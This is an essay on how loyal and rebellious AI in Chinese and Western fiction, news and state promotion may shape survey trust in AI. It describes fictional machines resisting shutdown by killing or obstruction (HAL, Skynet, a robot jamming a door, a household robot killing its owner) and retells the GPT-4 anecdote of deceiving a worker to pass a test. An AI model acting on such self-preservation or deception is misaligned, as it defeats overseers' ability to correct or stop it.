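# Stories of loyal and rebellious AI in China and the West, and their effect on public opinion and policy

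## Loyal and rebellious machines, and what surveys ask about AI

Pollsters regularly find people in China among the most favourable to artificial intelligence (AI) and people in the United States among the most wary. In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about a thousand people in each of five countries. In its report *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

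Writers who try to explain the gap often turn to fiction. In The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* (2026), the technology analyst Selina Xu contrasts Americans, who picture the Terminator, with Chinese readers and filmgoers, who know stories in which science rescues the nation. She also draws on a good deal of history and economics. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) makes a similar contrast between the West and Japan, where the robot hero Astro Boy fights human villains. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees is less sure that fiction explains the gap, and lists culture, politics, industry, history and religion as possible causes.

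### Two ways of portraying a machine

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that stresses some of its features and so suggests how to judge it. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* gives the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy. Two frames matter most here. The loyal companion frame portrays AI as a helper, friend or family member that stays faithful to the people it serves. The rebel frame portrays AI as a creation that turns against its makers or escapes their control. A typical rebel story has all four of Entman's elements: the problem is a machine that is out of control, the cause is its inventor's pride, the moral judgement is that the inventor was wrong to build it, and the remedy is to shut it down.

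Western literature has long had both loyal and rebellious machines. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of workshops with more than 150 experts, begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants faithfully serve the smith god Hephaestus. Medieval Christian writers imagined copper knights guarding secret gateways. The classic example of rebellion is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although its creature is biological. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their masters. Plenty of fiction about technology features neither loyal nor rebellious machines. Several of Xu's Chinese examples, such as *The Wandering Earth*, celebrate large-scale engineering and collective effort, and a reader can love such a story without forming any view on whether a robot would make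 a good friend.

Stories are also often vague about whom a machine is loyal to. Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend, patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates and invaders. The Royal Society's report calls him "the first killer robot", but a Cretan would have seen him as a faithful guard.

What a loyal robot does depends on whom or what it serves. Suppose a company leases a care robot to an elderly woman, who falls and asks the robot not to tell anyone. A robot loyal to its user tells no one. One loyal to its owner reports the fall to the company, which may add a charge to her next bill. One loyal to the state notifies the health authority and may also pass on the names of her visitors. One loyal to a mission, such as preventing injuries, locks the staircase against her wishes. One loyal to humanity might send her data to researchers, because other people fall too. The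 woman could fairly call any of the last four a traitor, even though each is loyal to the master or mission it serves.

Fiction can also base a machine's good conduct on a code. Ho and Hoang (2024) note in *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* that the three laws of robotics in "The Rooster Prince", by the Chinese writer Shuang Chimu, require robots to observe propriety. In its polling, Edelman asked people separately how comfortable they were with their employer, business, the media and government using AI.

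Loyalty differs from obedience, which is only doing what one is told. If a drunk man orders his self-driving car across a flooded bridge, an obedient car sets off, but a loyal one refuses. Goodwill differs from loyalty because it is impartial. If a ward has one dose of a drug left, a nursing robot with goodwill gives it to the sickest patient, while a robot loyal to its own patient saves it for him.

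Rebellion, unlike a malfunction, requires a purpose at odds with the people in charge. A warehouse robot malfunctions if it knocks over a shelf because dust has covered its sensor. It rebels if it jams the control-room door to stop the foreman from switching it off.

Accounts of real systems can blur that distinction. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a widely repeated story in which GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI, deceives a human worker to get past an online test meant to keep software out. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold it. OpenAI published nearly the same version in the model's "system card", a document on its training and failures, and left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. With those details included, the episode looks more like a machine carrying out an assignment than one acting on its own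 plan.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, uses finer categories than loyal and rebellious. It surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to turn these eight ideas into survey items for 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the results. The table paraphrases the survey's wording.

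| Hope | What AI might do | Paired fear | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people never die | Inhumanity | Alter bodies until people are more machine than human |
| Ease | Take over everyday tasks | Obsolescence | Make people dependent and replace them in jobs and social life |
| Gratification | Be the perfect friend, always there to listen | Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company |
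| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than humans |

Each fear grows out of the conditions that would fulfil the hope. A machine that does all the work leaves people without any, and a weapon strong enough to defeat every enemy would be dangerous if people lost control of it. In Cave and Dihal's scheme, the balance between hope and fear depends on control. The Royal Society's report also describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI. Dihal argued in a Cambridge lecture that the hopes are unstable because machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil them, and those qualities would also give the machines the autonomy to refuse.

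The rebel frame belongs under uprising, but it fits the survey item only loosely, since computers could become "more powerful than us" and still obey their owners. The loyal companion belongs mainly under gratification, the household servant under ease, and a guard like Talos under dominance. The loyal and rebel frames are therefore not opposite ends of one scale. Cave and Dihal pair the hope for a perfect friend with the fear of alienation, in which the machine stays loyal and does harm by being such good company. People who grew up with companion stories could therefore have many worries about AI without imagining a revolt.

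Of the eight ideas, only ease and immortality excited more British respondents than they concerned. The perfect friend concerned 30% and excited 11%, although the researchers had worded it as wholly positive. Only 16% had come across it in the media or in conversation, compared with 44% for uprising. Cave and colleagues called the reaction to the friend surprising and pointed to earlier evidence that people in Japan and South Korea like the idea much better. The obsolescence item was poorly worded. It mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation, which makes the results for both harder to interpret.

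The scheme comes from English-language Western material, and Cave and colleagues warn against extending their British results to other countries. A Chinese story will usually fit one of the eight categories, but the categories may not capture what matters to its readers. None is labelled national revival, the theme Xu finds running through Chinese science fiction since 1902.

### How a story could change an opinion

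Classifying stories does not show that they change people's minds. Media researchers have proposed several ways stories might do this, and each would produce different evidence.

Framing works through emphasis. A newspaper can report the same facts about a hospital's diagnostic software but open with either a patient whose tumour the software caught or a picture of a red-eyed robot. An experimenter can test the effect in an afternoon by giving two groups different versions and comparing their answers, but a difference found that day is little evidence that the effect will last until the next year.

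The American researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory in the 1970s to describe how long exposure to repeated media messages slowly shifts a person's picture of the world. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* explains that earlier researchers had mostly looked for the effect of a single message or genre, whereas cultivation theory concerns everything television shows. On this account, no one film would matter much, but four decades of *Terminator* sequels would, along with the British newspapers that, according to the Royal Society's report, invoke the Terminator when they discuss AI safety. One finding does not quite fit this account, because Cave and colleagues expected the tabloids' frequent use of the Terminator to make the idea of an AI uprising more familiar to people of lower socioeconomic status, but 39% of that group had heard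 of it, compared with 47% of better-off respondents.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define it as the concentration of attention, emotion and mental imagery on the events of the narrative. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" from 1 to 7. In theory, an absorbed reader puts up less resistance to what the story implies.

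The founding experiments are in Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). In the first, with 97 participants, people who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs that agreed with it more, but this could be because people enjoy stories they already agree with. The fourth, with 258 participants, used reading instructions to change how absorbed people became, and lower absorption led to weaker agreement. Telling readers that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. If the same is true of films about AI, knowing that the Terminator is fictional does little to stop the film from influencing viewers' beliefs.

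Green and Appel suggest that when a story contradicts people's own experience, they may become critical and stop being absorbed in it. Someone who uses a harmless AI assistant every day might find a killer computer in a film harder to take seriously, in which case the film would affect them less.

Stories may also have the more modest effect of giving people images to think with. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex* reviews research on audiences who use fiction "actively, selectively and critically". A person can mention Frankenstein in an argument about gene editing without believing the novel's story. *Scary Robots* reports something similar. When asked to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots, and 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who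 loves his human mother, and two named *The Terminator*. Fourteen people are too few to prove anything, as Cave and colleagues acknowledge, but their answers are a reason not to assume which film a Westerner has in mind.

### What a survey question measures

Any of these effects would have to show up in answers to particular survey questions, and those questions differ. Edelman asked how much people trust AI as a technology on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust, so a respondent who chose six, one point above the middle, counts the same as one who chose nine. Edelman separately asked whether people embrace or reject the growing use of AI.

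In surveys about AI, the word "trust" can mean several things. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* (2026), an essay on Chinese enthusiasm for AI and the mass layoffs of the 1990s, points out that people who say they trust AI could mean that they trust the technology, that they trust its output, or that they expect it to bring opportunities too important to miss. Distrust is also ambiguous. An American may distrust a chatbot because it invents court cases, which is a complaint about competence, or because they doubt whose side it is on, which is the concern in stories of rebellious machines. A single trust score cannot separate the two.

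Perceived risk is how harmful or threatening a person believes AI to be, whatever the actual danger. Perceived benefit is the good a person expects from it. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) measured them separately rather than treating one as the opposite of the other, asking 52 people in Germany and 60 in China about 71 possible AI futures. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about benefits to society, but in a regression on their overall valuation of AI, perceived risk (−0.463) had about as much weight as perceived benefit (+0.484). These convenience samples were too small to represent the two countries, but they show that people who are optimistic about AI can also take its risks into account.

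Policy support is agreement with a specific kind of government action on AI, whether that action restricts the technology or promotes it. It differs from confidence in the regulator. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries and asked whether AI made them concerned or excited. It asked separately whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI.

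One person can score high on trust, risk, benefit and policy support together without contradiction. For example, a radiographer may rely on AI to flag suspicious scans, have rarely seen it miss one, and expect it to save many lives. She may also expect fraudsters to clone her parents' voices, think half her department may lose their jobs, and want the government to license such systems before anyone sells them. She may trust the AI partly because of the licence. The Star's *The East-West AI divide* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports similar reasoning among some Chinese parents, who said they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit harmful ones.

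There are three views on why the Chinese and American answers differ so much. The first is that Western fiction taught people to fear machines that rebel, while Chinese fiction taught people to welcome machines that serve. The second is that people trust what they use and what their government and news media present as useful. This view draws on Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI* and on the experts in Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026), who partly blame American scepticism on the lack of a clear public vision of AI's benefits. The third is that the contrast is exaggerated, because no society has a single way of imagining technology, even where institutions support one shared vision of the future (a "sociotechnical imaginary"), as Schneider and Yu (2025) argue in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*.

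## The view that stories explain the difference in trust

People who say that fiction explains the difference in trust rarely spell out their reasoning. It needs four premises:

1. Popular fiction in the West dwells on machines that rebel.
2. Popular fiction in China dwells on machines that serve people and keep them company.
3. Audiences absorb these expectations and apply them to real AI.
4. The expectations then affect how far people trust AI and which rules they want for it.

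The argument fails if any one of these is false. For example, even if Americans often watched films about killer robots, this would not explain the poll results unless the films made them more afraid of real AI.

### Western machines that rebel

The case that Western fiction dwells on rebellion rests on a few very famous works. Selina Xu, in The Ideas Letter, writes that stories of "Promethean urge and dystopian doom" suffuse American culture, referring to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and was punished. She traces these stories back to *Frankenstein* and to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), from the century when machines took over much of England's work. Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* lists *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* among the films that explore what AI might do to society, often showing it as a threat to humans.

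The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* wants company. An essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University recounts how Victor Frankenstein runs away as soon as it comes to life. It learns to speak and write alone, and the people it meets reject it. When it asks Victor for a mate, he agrees, but then he imagines the pair having children and destroys the unfinished female while the creature watches. The creature, which has already killed Victor's small brother, then kills his best friend and his bride. The popular films left most of this out and encouraged audiences to see the monster as evil from the start. The *Frankenstein Monster* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Shelley's original as a gentle soul whom people gradually make monstrous by recoiling from him.

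Karel Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.* are factory workers. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* traces their name to the Czech *robota* (forced labour), and that word to *rab* (slave). At first the robots want nothing, because their makers left out whatever a worker does not need. Then a woman who pities them persuades a scientist to make some of them more sensitive, and one of these says he wants no master and would like to be one himself. At a 2020 seminar on Chinese science fiction, summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the Chinese novelist Xia Jia read the robots as a comment on how capitalism treats workers as intelligent objects without souls. Čapek might have agreed, since he told critics he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's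 Universal Robots)*.

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), wants to finish the mission. After it wrongly reports a faulty part, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through a window and starts killing the crew. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because it has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the people it is supposed to inform.

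Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), is a defence computer that concludes that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked after its operators panicked and tried to shut it down. The Terminator itself, the cyborg most people picture, is obedient and tries to carry out Skynet's order to kill a woman.

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm human bodies for energy because humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' sunlight. The machines keep their captives' minds occupied with a simulated world. The film leaves open who struck first. In *The Second Renaissance*, an animated prequel from 2003, the trouble begins when a household robot kills its owner, who was about to scrap it.

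People are partly to blame in all of these stories. A viewer could come away afraid of machines or with a low opinion of the people who build them. Someone who mainly distrusts the builders might want rules for companies more than limits on the technology.

The American writer Isaac Asimov disliked stories of rebellious robots. In his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", he introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" for "the unreasoning human fear of robots". Asimov thought that *Frankenstein* and its adaptations had an enormous influence on the popular imagination, partly because they expressed an older fear of dangerous knowledge. He answered, in a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes at length, that knives have hilts and stairs have banisters, and that a robot is one more artefact its makers can design to be safe. From 1939 he wrote stories about robots as "the servants, friends and allies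 of humanity". He gave them three laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival.

Asimov was complaining about the dominance of rebellious robots in Western fiction decades before anyone polled the public on AI, which supports the view that such stories were dominant. But his own robots are mostly loyal, and he was among the most popular science fiction writers in the West. A handful of classics cannot establish what Western audiences usually see. That would require counting the loyal and rebellious machines in a large sample of popular books and films, and giving more weight to the works with the biggest audiences.

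### Chinese machines that serve

Chinese stories about obliging machines are very old. Bourne retells several in *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*. Zhang Zhuo, a scholar who died around 730, wrote about a polite robot that poured wine at parties, and a collection from 978 includes a mechanical maid who did her master's housework. Bourne argues that wealth in a farming society depended on labour, so people dreamed of extra workers. In her oldest example, however, a robot flirts with a king's concubines, and the frightened king has it taken apart.

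The science fiction scholar Wu Yan described something similar in Chinese stories written before the economic reforms of the late 1970s. According to the Berggruen Institute, he said writers at the time barely distinguished computers, robots and AI, and tended to present them all as "educational and obedient servants to humankind". Worries about rebellious AI came later.

One of these servants, a stainless-steel robot called Iron Egg, reached many children through a comic book published in 1980. Publishers printed at least three million copies. In the story, a young reporter visits Future City and stays with the family that owns the robot. The comic was based on Ye Yonglie's short novel *Little Smarty Travels to the Future*, which he drafted in the early 1960s but could not publish until 1978 (Henningsen, 2020).

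In the English translation of the comic, Ye and Pan's *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (2020), the reporter at first mistakes the robot Iron Egg for a monster, but soon accepts tea from it. Iron Egg plays chess with the 120-year-old great-grandfather and serves as "kitchen director". The family's son explains that it follows whatever instructions people put into its electronic brain. At ten in the evening it knocks on the boys' door, announces bedtime and turns off the light, because great-grandfather has programmed it to. Elsewhere in the city, robots operate lathes, pack goods and photograph drivers who break the traffic rules.

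Iron Egg is a better example of service than of companionship, and its story had an official purpose. The comic opens by telling children that China can become as prosperous as Future City only if they study hard during the Four Modernizations, the government's programme for agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. Ye was also a key contributor to *A Hundred Thousand Whys*, the children's science series that Xu mentions as a source of Chinese ideas about machines. A child who felt hopeful about robots in 1980 could have got that hope from Iron Egg, a science book or government policy, and it is hard now to tell which.

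Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer" (2014) is about caring for old people. Tongtong's grandfather needs more help than the family can give, so her father brings home a prototype carer called Ah Fu. According to Black Gate's *A to Z Review*, Tongtong soon realises that Ah Fu is not really a robot. A man she calls Uncle Wang controls it remotely and can understand her grandfather's regional speech. Carers who work this way can look after more people because they no longer have to travel. The story then turns to what the grandfather's experience can still offer other people. It portrays machines in the home warmly, but the kindness comes from people, so a reader could love the story and still distrust a machine that ran itself.

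A count of the AI stories that Chinese audiences watch would have to include foreign ones. Chinese viewers of *The Matrix*, for example, have seen the same rebellious machines as American viewers.

### Daoist immortals and clever machines

Some writers trace the difference in trust to much older ideas. In a bold version of this claim, Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) predicts that the "most culturally prepared" societies will be best at steering superintelligence (AI that surpasses human capability), and argues that China's Confucian and Daoist heritage prepares it better than most.

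Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, gives a fuller argument in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. She finds that China's three main schools of thought do not rank human beings above the rest of nature for their reason and self-consciousness, as anthropocentrism does. For Confucians and Daoists, humanity stands between heaven and earth and flourishes by following the laws of nature. Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many. People who think this way have always believed that they share the universe with beings more capable than themselves. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, and Song suggests that AI "could be just another form of super-being". She also points to the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, which teaches that the world is always changing and so makes a new kind of machine less of a shock.

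Rees writes that monotheistic cultures in the West tend to reserve the soul, free will and intelligence for humans, and that a thinking machine threatens this special status. In a culture where an animal or a place can have a spirit, a machine might have one too. The psychologist Kai Chi Yam and his colleagues have based a theory of attitudes to robots on this kind of animism.

But early followers of the schools Song draws on often criticised machines, as an extract from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* in Big Think (2025) points out. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, a gardener who waters his plots from a jar refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because he believes that people who use machines end up with machine-like hearts. The extract cites the text's warning against "clever machines" as evidence that some worries about technology are universal, and compares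 it with European anxiety about photography and the steam engine. It also gives examples of Chinese enthusiasm. The Mohists, an ancient school, took the side of artisans, and the eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo saw no conflict between Confucius and technology. A writer can therefore find a precedent in Chinese tradition for almost any attitude to AI. The extract adds that the claim of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI can easily serve business and geopolitical interests.

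Some facts Song reports count against a simple version of her argument. She says human-centred thinking is prevalent in today's rapidly industrialising China. Many Chinese philosophers are calm about AI because they doubt machines will ever be more intelligent than people, a reason that has little to do with immortals. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed, especially about robots that take over family duties such as looking after the old. "Tongtong's Summer" depicts help of that kind.

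It is also unclear how much philosophers' opinions influence other people. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes a talk in which Professor Zhang defended ancient Chinese philosophers against the charge that their disdain for technology had held back its development in China. Zhang pointed to new inventions in one dynasty after another. But if the philosophers' disdain had so little effect on technology, their ease with superhuman beings may not explain much about modern opinion polls.

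### Slavery and housework

Virginia Conn of the Stevens Institute of Technology and Nathaniel Isaacson of North Carolina State University instead point to the history of labour. Both told Domino Theory, an online magazine, that slavery has left Americans particularly nervous about handing over their housework, even to a humanoid robot. Conn sees the many robot uprisings in American science fiction as a sign of this anxiety, and says such stories are much less common in China. A household robot resembles a slave in that somebody owns it, it earns nothing and it cannot leave, so people who know the history of slavery may well expect it to revolt.

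Some American fiction supports them. Rees points out that Asimov's three laws keep his robots in permanent serfdom. *The Second Renaissance* refers to slavery more directly, when the lawyer at the household robot's trial quotes from *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Black Americans.

In China, household robots recall an old promise, described by Isaacson, that the socialist state would free people from housework so that they could join the productive labour force. Conn reads *Little Smarty* in this light, because Iron Egg does the chores and so gives the mother, a scholar and researcher, time for other things. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, finds a wider version of the same hope in Confucianism and communism, which both advocate freedom from material necessity.

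The comic shows women as a little less emancipated than Conn suggests. Both parents go out to work, but on the reporter's second morning the mother makes breakfast with Iron Egg while the father is already at an oil field doing an interview. Later writers have been even more sceptical. Hua Li of Montana State University told Domino Theory about a story by Tang Fei in which an AI runs the household and relieves the wife of her chores, but only the husband can configure it.

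Isaacson also sees the robots' duties changing with the country's needs. In *Dislocation*, a 1980s film comedy, a man builds a robot to sit through meetings and banquets for him. In newer stories such as "Tongtong's Summer", robots help the young look after their grandparents, and Conn links this to the shrinking number of young people who could do it without help.

This explanation accounts for why so many fictional rebels begin as servants, which the argument from Daoism does not. It explains the origins of the rebel plot less well. Shelley was English and Čapek was Czech, and *robota* was the labour that European peasants owed their lords. China had household slavery too, and the Qing government outlawed it only in its last years. If American slavery is the main cause, Americans should be warier of robot servants than Czechs or Swedes are, which a survey could check.

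Another problem with attributing the distrust to films is that both could have the same cause. If the memory of slavery makes Americans wary of robots and also leads them to write about uprisings, wariness and uprising stories would occur together even if no story had changed anyone's mind.

### From stories to opinions and rules

People who hold this view mostly assume that stories change minds. A writer in Asia Times traces much of today's alarm about AI to science fiction about systems that run out of control. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that a growing number of computer scientists accept the influence of popular narratives and want to put fiction to better use. In CommBox's entry on *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, the publisher's description says that Hollywood dominates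 perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond.

The best reason to believe this view is that, until chatbots became popular at the end of 2022, most people had talked to AI only through simple voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, if at all. Their idea of a machine that wanted something or refused an order came largely from films and novels. Green and Brock found that stories generally persuaded readers as much when labelled fiction as when labelled fact, which makes the view more plausible. Researchers can test it by showing people different stories and asking them about real AI some weeks later, when the first impression has had time to fade. They can also compare people in the same country who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch none, though fans of the genre may already have liked technology.

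Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, extends the argument to policy. He discusses an open letter in which hundreds of mostly Western public figures called for a ban or moratorium on artificial superintelligence. He links such appeals to "Promethean guilt", a feeling that unrestrained innovation leads to disaster, which he finds in both *Frankenstein* and the Manhattan Project. He writes that Chinese policymakers ask how to fit AI to social stability and productivity.

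Yet Krikke thinks the letter's signatories fear machine intelligence less than they distrust the motives of the companies building it. He also attributes Chinese calm partly to confidence that the country's institutions can manage AI. Xu, who draws a sharp contrast between the two bodies of fiction, gives more weight to memories of poverty and of the Opium Wars, when industrial powers defeated a China that had been slow to industrialise. People concluded from that history, she writes, that a country either masters technology or is defeated by the technology of others.

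If stories of revolt explain much of the difference in trust, surveys should show a particular pattern. Chinese and American respondents should differ most over machines escaping human control, and much less over fraud or lost jobs, which people can fear without such stories. Within each country, people who expect an uprising should trust AI less and want tighter limits on it. The gap between the countries should also shrink when researchers compare Chinese and American respondents with the same expectations about an uprising. Statisticians call this mediation, meaning that expectations appear to carry some of the effect of country on trust. Even that would not prove that the stories came first, since people who already distrust AI may find a robot revolt easier to believe in.

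## The view that government, news and daily use explain it

The main alternative to the story-based view is that government, news coverage and daily use explain the difference in trust. On this account, fiction reflects public opinion more than it shapes it, and Chinese writers produce hopeful stories about robots because officials encourage them and readers already think well of technology.

The view combines three mechanisms that could work separately. The first is official promotion, in which a government makes AI a national goal and people who share the goal, or who trust the government, come to favour the technology. If promotion matters, opinion should shift within a few years of a change in policy, even though people still remember the same films. People who trust their government should also trust AI more than others in the same country do, and they should most favour the uses that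 officials praise.

News coverage would influence opinion through the events reporters choose and the tone they take. If it does, people in the same country who follow different outlets should have different views of AI, even if they grew up with the same films. Their worries should also reflect what those outlets report, so a regular reader of American newspapers would worry more about biased software and greedy companies than about a robot revolt.

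People may trust AI simply because it saves them time or money, whatever officials or reporters say about it. If so, opinion should differ between the people AI serves and the workers it manages. For example, a customer who gets a hot lunch in half an hour through a delivery app should think better of algorithms than the rider who runs red lights to bring it, even if both read *Little Smarty* as children.

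The story-based view gives no reason to expect any of these splits. If stories set people's expectations early in life, attitudes should change slowly, as one generation's films replace another's.

### AI as a national goal

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covered public opinion as well as research and investment. In a passage quoted in *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (van Noort, 2022), the State Council told officials to use traditional and new media for "timely publicity of new progress in AI". Zeng, whom van Noort cites, noticed that state media often ran stories in which AI reunited families with lost children or helped the police catch criminals, both uses of surveillance that might otherwise make people uneasy.

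The state also promotes the technology through entertainment. In 2025, robots from the Chinese company Unitree danced in the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's variety show for the Lunar New Year. Nathaniel Isaacson told Domino Theory that he regarded the dance as a political performance meant to show the Communist Party's competence. He has also noticed that some recent Chinese writing about household robots presents them as competing with Elon Musk's. He thinks this writing focuses more on national pride than on how the technology will affect people.

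People can be proud of their country's robots without trusting them. A viewer could cheer dancing robots as she would an Olympic team and still not want one in her kitchen. If a pollster then asks whether she trusts AI, her answer may reflect that pride.

The 2017 plan alone cannot explain much, because Chinese opinion was already unusual a year later. *Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (De Boer, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 index from the advertising group Dentsu Aegis Network and the consultancy Oxford Economics. In China, 65% of people believed that AI and robotics would create more job opportunities, compared with 23% in the United States. One year of publicity is unlikely to have opened a gap that wide. But Chinese officials were promoting technology long before 2017, as the preface to *Little Smarty* shows, and people's existing confidence in trains and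 telephones may have extended to AI.

### What journalists told their audiences

News coverage also differed before the plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The match made the front page of *The New York Times*, and people in China, where the game comes from, followed it intensely. The Chinese press was more likely than the American press to portray AlphaGo as unthreatening. Researchers who compared the coverage attributed this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. Their result only partly supports the institutional view, because the coverage may have differed as a result of the journalists' different cultures.

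De Boer and colleagues studied coverage of social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people. They picked 30 articles at random from each of four newspapers, *China Daily*, *The Japan Times*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, all published between 2009 and 2018. Five coders judged the tone of the articles and noted which consequences of robots they discussed. The analysis covers 118 statements from the 120 articles. Tone was positive in 47 of the 60 statements from the Asian papers and in 23 of the 58 from the Western ones. It was negative in 4 of the Asian statements and probably in 18 of the Western ones. (One table gives 40, but only 18 fits the totals elsewhere in the paper.)

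The consequences they recorded are more informative than the overall tone:

| Consequence of social robots | Asian papers (of 60) | Western papers (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Social benefit | 39 | 40 |
| Health or safety benefit | 28 | 30 |
| Economic benefit | 28 | 12 |
| Social harm | 10 | 22 |
| Health or safety harm | 5 | 20 |
| Unfairness or inequality | 2 | 11 |
| Economic harm | 10 | 9 |

Western papers reported social and health benefits about as often as the Asian papers did, but they said less about economic gains and more about several kinds of harm. A British reader might learn that a care robot can keep an old man company but might also drop him, while a reader of *China Daily* would more often learn only about the companionship. The coding scheme had no category for robots that rebel, so the study cannot show whether stories like *The Terminator* contributed to the extra coverage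 of harm.

Some of these categories were hard to apply. The coders' agreement on negative health and safety consequences was at first only 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.86 after they discussed their disagreements and tightened the definitions. De Boer and colleagues also found no change over time in either the Asian or the Western papers. If the government's growing interest in AI was driving the tone of *China Daily*, the paper should have become more positive, but the sample is too small to rule out that influence.

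Van Noort studied the English-language YouTube channel of CGTN, China's international state broadcaster. On 11 March 2021 she searched the channel for "Artificial Intelligence" and took the first 50 videos, which dated from 2016 onwards. She examined which emotions the videos expressed and for what purpose, but did not count how often each emotion occurred. The videos used hope to present China as a contender catching up with the United States, and pride to show off its smart airports, hospital software and start-ups. They attributed some of the fear to Americans, as when one host asked a guest whether the United States was "really scared" of China's progress.

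Other videos discussed fears that anyone might have, including lost jobs, deepfakes and the misuse of personal data. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, therefore wrongly describes risk as almost entirely absent from the Chinese media van Noort examined. Chinese state television also discusses the rebel frame, at least for foreigners. One presenter cited Stephen Hawking's prediction that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. In another video, an entrepreneur mentioned people who believe AI will get out of control, then reassured viewers that workers had always moved on to new kinds of jobs.

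CGTN and *China Daily*'s English edition mainly serve foreign audiences. China blocks YouTube, so few of the people whose trust in AI needs explaining can have watched these videos. The videos are good evidence of how the Chinese state wants the world to see its AI industry, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary people in China hear about AI.

The most recent and by far the largest comparison, Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), also uses English-language news. It covers articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and another 4,000 from the same searches were mainly about something else. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified each article's moral, reduced it to two or three keywords and rated the article as negative, neutral or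 positive. People checked the keywords for 100 of the AI articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant.

The morals of North American stories leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while progress, prosperity and cooperation were more typical of the other regions. Greed and exploitation are faults of the people who build or sell a technology, and a machine's owner could be guilty of both even if the machine were perfectly obedient.

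Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were negative about AI in particular or about everything. In their statistical model, a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other three regions. But North American articles on other subjects had a 40.8% chance. This is a problem for the story-based view. If *Frankenstein* and Skynet had made North American journalists dread AI above other things, their articles about AI should be more negative than their articles on other subjects, not less.

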